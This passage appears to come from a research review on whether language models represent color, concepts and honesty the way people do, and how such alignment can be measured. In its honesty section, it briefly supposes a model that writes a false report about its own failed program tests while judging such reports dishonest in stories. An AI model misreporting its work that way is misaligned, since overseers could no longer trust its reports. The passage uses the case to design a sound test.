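The same experiment could show whether a model has one color space or several. If the color part found with hex codes also controls the ratings when the model receives words or image patches, the model probably converts all three into a common form. The name system would fail this test in a recognizable way, because its ratings would stay constant until the name changed and then jump.

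Interventions can mislead too. If an intervention has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the answer changes, the experimenter may have pushed the model into a state it never reaches by itself, as Gupta and colleagues' work on weekdays suggests. The best evidence therefore comes from small changes between hidden states that real colors produce. It also helps to erase the color part of the hidden state and check whether similarity ratings get worse while answers on other subjects do not.

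### Does matching structure bear on experience?

In their 2025 study, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita and colleagues used unsupervised alignment to ask whether people experience colors alike. They matched groups with typical vision to one another and did the same for groups with red–green deficiency, for whom 57 percent of the colors matched correctly. When they matched a typical group to a color-deficient one, only 3.8 percent of the colors matched correctly.

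Kawakita and colleagues concluded in an earlier abstract that, from a structural perspective, one typical person's red is indeed another's. In the 2025 version, they say more cautiously that the two are "relationally equivalent". They treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Their cautionary example is language models such as GPT-4, whose color ratings align with people's but which they do not claim are conscious.

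Allen says the hypothesis behind the research is that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences. The paper explicitly rejects that inference, so the objection applies better to press coverage, which called the study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of color. Allen also makes a point that applies to the paper itself. If you and I experience red differently, we may experience every other color differently too, and the overall structure could still be the same. Unsupervised alignment could not detect such a difference.

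A failed match in the data is weak evidence that two people's experiences differ. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that experiences must differ if their structures do not map onto each other exactly. But only about half the colors matched between groups with typical vision, and noise in the ratings probably explains much of the mismatch.

The researchers also acknowledge that similarity judgments may reflect knowledge of concepts as well as experience. This effect can be large, since color-deficient people reproduce the typical color circle when they judge color names instead of color samples. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* suggests that the degree to which people's learned conceptual structures align could measure how far language and culture have led them to similar structures.

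Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it leads to, are less troubled by the limits of behavioral evidence. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, notes that functionalists themselves argue for such limits. It also says that color experience depends on relations outside color space. These could include links between red and heat, blood or ripe fruit. Such links can distinguish colors that the distances between colors alone cannot, just as a fourth point can distinguish the corners of an equilateral triangle.

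Another reply, *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999), argues that Palmer, in his thought experiment about a "color machine", greatly underestimates how complex a machine would have to be to have the same relations among its colors as people have among their color experiences. GPT-4 resembles a simple color machine, but its similarity ratings cover only a small part of what people can do with color. Kawakita and colleagues propose adding comparisons across the senses, reasoning that more relations characterize an experience more uniquely.

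A functionalist would therefore want to know much more about a model before crediting it with color experience, and no amount of matching behavior would satisfy someone who accepts Palmer's constraint. On either view, the color ratings collected so far do not settle whether a model experiences anything.

### What each kind of result rules out

| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
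|---|---|---|
| Ratings correlate with people's | Random or unrelated answers | Whether the model distinguishes shades within a color family, and how it produces the ratings |
| Unsupervised alignment matches most colors | Agreement only on broad families, the plain CIEDE2000 formula, a small stock of names | A corrected formula, detailed knowledge of many names, a learned color space |
| Distances between hidden states match people's | The absence of any related arrangement in that layer | Whether the match comes from color or from something that accompanies it, and whether the model uses it |
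| Distances between hidden states do not match people's | The idea that human-like color distances dominate the layer | Color information in a small part of the layer |
| A linear probe recovers color, with suitable controls | The absence of color information from the layer | Whether the information affects any answer |
| Changing the color part of a hidden state changes the answers as predicted | The idea that this part has no effect on the answers | Whether the model normally relies on it, and whether other color tasks use it too |
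| Two people's similarity structures match | Swaps that would change the distances | Whether their experiences are the same |

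## How should shared representation be checked in other domains?

Shared representation is unusually easy to check for color. Three numbers describe any color, an international standard provides a formula for the approximate distance between two colors, and speakers of more than a hundred languages have named the same 330 chips. RSA and unsupervised alignment can also be used in other domains, because they need only a set of items and people's judgments of how similar the items are. But for domains such as illnesses, jokes or promises, researchers have no standard way to sample items evenly and no formula for estimating similarity when human data are scarce.

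### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, review work from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They find that researchers in all three fields pursue three different aims:

- Measuring alignment means finding out how similar two representations are as they stand. Using RSA to compare a model's embeddings with CIELAB is an example.
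- Bridging means bringing two representations into a shared space, often with a fitted map. A linear probe from hidden states to color coordinates does this.
- Increasing alignment means changing at least one system to improve the match, for instance by training a model on people's color ratings.

A fitted mapping between two representations can succeed even when their direct match is poor. The review describes a study in which most vision models matched people's similarity judgments badly until the researchers fitted a linear transformation. The models contained the relevant information, but the distances between items in their original representations were not human-like.

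Training a model on human ratings can increase its alignment with people, but those ratings can then no longer test that alignment independently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which training models on some of people's ratings of sensory and bodily experience substantially improved the models' own ratings. Researchers would need a different task to find out whether such training changes more than the ratings.

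Alignment has to be measured directly, because a model can perform well without representing things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that better object-recognition models often match human judgments less closely. In another study they cite, models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them could learn new tasks from fewer examples than models in between.

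### Do capable models converge?

Checking would be easier if all capable models formed the same representation, because findings about one would apply to the rest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their argument starts from the idea that a photograph and its caption record the same event. Some networks learn to give two observations a and b similar embeddings if they often occur together. In the ideal case,

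f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where the left side multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for photographs as for captions, and both networks would learn the same table of similarities.

Real captions do not correspond one-to-one with what they describe. If writers call ten shades "red", the distances among those shades can't be recovered from the word alone. Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how well their representations match.

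They also tested the idea on color. They sampled pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection and calculated the PMI of their colors. For text, they put 20 color words into three short sentences and took embeddings from two language models. They arranged each set of colors in three dimensions by multidimensional scaling, then rotated, scaled and if necessary mirrored the result to fit CIELAB. They conclude that images and text yield roughly the same perceptual arrangement.

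They present this match as pictures, so its closeness is hard to judge. Abdou and colleagues, whose method they adapted, found rank correlations with CIELAB of at most 0.33. The image result may also be nearly automatic, because neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface and so colors with similar RGB values often occur together. RGB distances already resemble human ones, and a comparison with plain RGB would show whether co-occurrence adds anything beyond that resemblance.

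The hypothesis rests mainly on a larger test with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared pairs out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

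### Neighbors, distances and the size of the test

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on some measures by chance. Embeddings with more dimensions raise the score for unrelated data, and more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. Their correction is to shuffle the captions, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layers, and find the score c that only 5 percent of shuffled runs exceed. Then

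calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

with anything below zero set to zero. A raw score of 0.30 with c at 0.20 becomes 0.125.

This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. Studies of color that report a model's best layer need the same correction.

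*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement extends beyond near neighbors. The paper compares models by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. More capable models agreed more on these links too, but the trend weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. That requirement was very strict. At the middle of three settings, a 1 percent difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and two groups of people rating the same colors would surely differ by more than that. The result shows that distances differ at least slightly between models, but they could still be broadly similar.

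The score also depends on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors among up to 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the ten-neighbor score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may pick the same car because it is the only one. When there are many cars, the vision model may pick one in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

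When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, the match stayed stable. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are also about 1 percent, so they argue that the agreement Gröger's team found is itself coarse. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend.

Their other results are less clear-cut. On labeled photographs with long captions, the RSA score between vision and language models was 51 to 58 percent of the score between vision models. Within single classes, such as one breed of dog, it was 77 to 85 percent. Between class averages, it was 84 percent of the score for the least similar vision models (0.79 compared with 0.94). By this measure, fine structure matches about as well as coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what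 two models share by the full set of criteria they meet, which seems sensible when different criteria give such different results.

### Agreement that comes from language

Models could also agree because they learned from similar text. Loyola and colleagues concluded that text-only models share a geometry of color language rather than of color perception, and they present color as a limit on the Platonic hypothesis. They leave open whether the same is true of shapes, spatial relations and sounds.

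The two explanations are hard to separate because most people who write about color can see it, so their usage partly reflects how colors look. Cases where usage and perception differ would be the most informative. For example, if several text-only models place red and blue too close together because both appear in descriptions of flags, the models share an error that comes from language.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but rejects the claim that this structure reflects an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching patterns of similarity do not determine what a representation is about. For safety checks, this means that agreement among models cannot replace human data, since ten models trained on much the same web pages can make the same mistake.

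### What other domains show

Sensory knowledge in general seems harder to learn from text than color. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 concepts. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features and worst on motor ones. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images, did better than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

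These models differed in more than their exposure to images, a problem that also affects the color comparisons. Models in the color studies compared particular colors, while these models rated features of whole concepts. In the university's example, pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, although pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste. A model could rate smells badly and still identify which foods are alike.

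A model's representation of photographed objects can match people's at the level of broad categories but not individual objects. Takahashi and colleagues applied the unsupervised alignment method from the 93-color experiment to 1,854 objects, using 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three. CLIP matched at best about 20 percent of the objects, which is below GPT-4's 91 percent for colors but far above the one in 1,854 expected from guessing. Networks trained on images without labels or captions could not match individual objects, but they found the right broad category, such as animals or vehicles, more often than chance.

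*From Tokens to Thoughts* reports a similar split for words. It compares more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. At each model's best layer, clusters of embeddings scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But most models' embeddings hardly reflected typicality, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The correlations with people's typicality ratings were mostly below 0.2.

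The paper's finding that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do sounds like the information bottleneck (IB) results for color, but the two scores measure different things. The score here, for which lower is better, is

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from the cluster's center)

where I(X;C) is the number of bits a cluster reveals about an item. The distances come from embeddings, and the clusters come from k-means, a method that looks for groups with small squared distances. The model's clusters therefore have a built-in advantage over human categories.

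Without a space that approximates human perception, an efficiency score may only show that a model's categories suit its own distances. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, for an average squared distance of 0.25. If people group 0 with 4 and 1 with 5, the average is 4. Both groupings require 1 bit, so with β = 1 the model scores 1.25 and people score 5, where lower is better, even if the human grouping fits human similarity perfectly. The color studies avoid this problem because they use distances in CIELAB, which approximates human perception, to score both people's and models' words.

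### A procedure from the color studies

The color studies suggest six checks, all of which start from human judgments of the same items:

| Check | Why color studies need it | How to do it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | fastText came close to much larger language models | Score shared words, simple word vectors and an untrained network in the same way |
| Item-level matching | CIEDE2000 had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings but matched only 4 of 93 colors | Match individual items without labels, and report agreement within categories |
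| Several input formats | GPT-4 named colors worse from CIELAB coordinates than from hex codes | Use descriptions, dialogues, images and other languages |
| Invented labels | A model can copy the boundaries of English words | Teach people and models new words from the same examples |
| Human variation | Two groups of English speakers scored only 0.75 against each other | Compare the model's score with the score between two human groups of the same size |
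| Intervention | A probe can find information that the model does not use | Change the hidden state and predict which answers should change |

Failing one check does not always mean that the representation is missing, as the naming results with CIELAB coordinates showed.

### Trying it on honesty

Developers want models to be honest, so they would benefit from knowing whether a model distinguishes kinds of honesty and dishonesty as people do. A researcher could write 60 short cases in which someone lies, makes an honest mistake, misleads with a true statement, tells a white lie or leaves something out. These cases make 1,770 pairs. If each person rates 160 pairs, about 55 people can supply five ratings per pair, and a second group of the same size would show how well people agree.

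A model might rate the cases by something that usually accompanies dishonesty, such as a false statement or a bad outcome. The baselines should therefore include both, and the cases should separate them, for example by including a harmless lie that protects a surprise party and a pharmacist's honest mistake that kills a patient. Item-level matching would then show whether the model distinguishes a white lie from a misleading truth or only sorts cases into honest and dishonest.

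The test formats should include situations where the model itself has something to report, such as a program that failed its tests. A model could classify a false report in a story as dishonest and still write one itself. Color tests have less of this problem, because naming a color is much the same task whoever does it.

The researcher could use the invented labels "tovo" for misleading truths and "feglu" for outright lies, without defining either word. People and the model would then label new cases, such as a seller who says nothing while a buyer talks about a repair that never happened. A model that translates both words as "dishonest" would have no basis for choosing between them.

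The intervention could start from pairs of cases that differ only in whether the speaker knew the statement was false. Moving the hidden state for an honest mistake partway toward the one for the matching lie should make the model rate the case as less honest, without changing its rating of the harm done. The same change should affect the model's own reports if they depend on this part of the hidden state. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that a concept measured inside a model may have little effect on how it performs a task, and that such methods mostly detect concepts researchers already know to look for.

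### Where the procedure breaks down

Similarity ratings do not show which end of a scale is which. Suppose people place a lie at −2 on a scale of honesty, a misleading truth at −1, a tactful answer at 1 and a frank one at 2. A model that reverses every sign has the same distances and a perfect RSA score, although it treats lies as honest. The irregular shape of color space makes such reversals detectable, but nobody knows whether the space of honesty is irregular enough. Researchers therefore also have to ask directly which cases are honest.

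The choice of cases is another weakness. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can change how well vision and language models match by selecting particular images. Color studies limit this freedom by using the Munsell grid. In a study of honesty, researchers have to decide how many white lies to include, and a different mix could change the score. Sixty ordinary cases may also include none of the rare situations in which a model's dishonesty would do the most damage.

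The main difficulty is that people may not all represent honesty the same way. If half of them consider a white lie almost the same as any other lie and half consider it almost the same as kindness, the average falls in the middle. A model that places it there matches the average perfectly but matches no one's actual view. Much of the disagreement between groups in the color experiment was probably noise, which more ratings would reduce, but more ratings would not settle whether a white lie is dishonest.

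Researchers can partly deal with this by looking for groups of people who agree among themselves and comparing the model with each group. That would show whose concept of honesty the model comes closest to, but researchers can't determine from similarity data which concept it ought to have.
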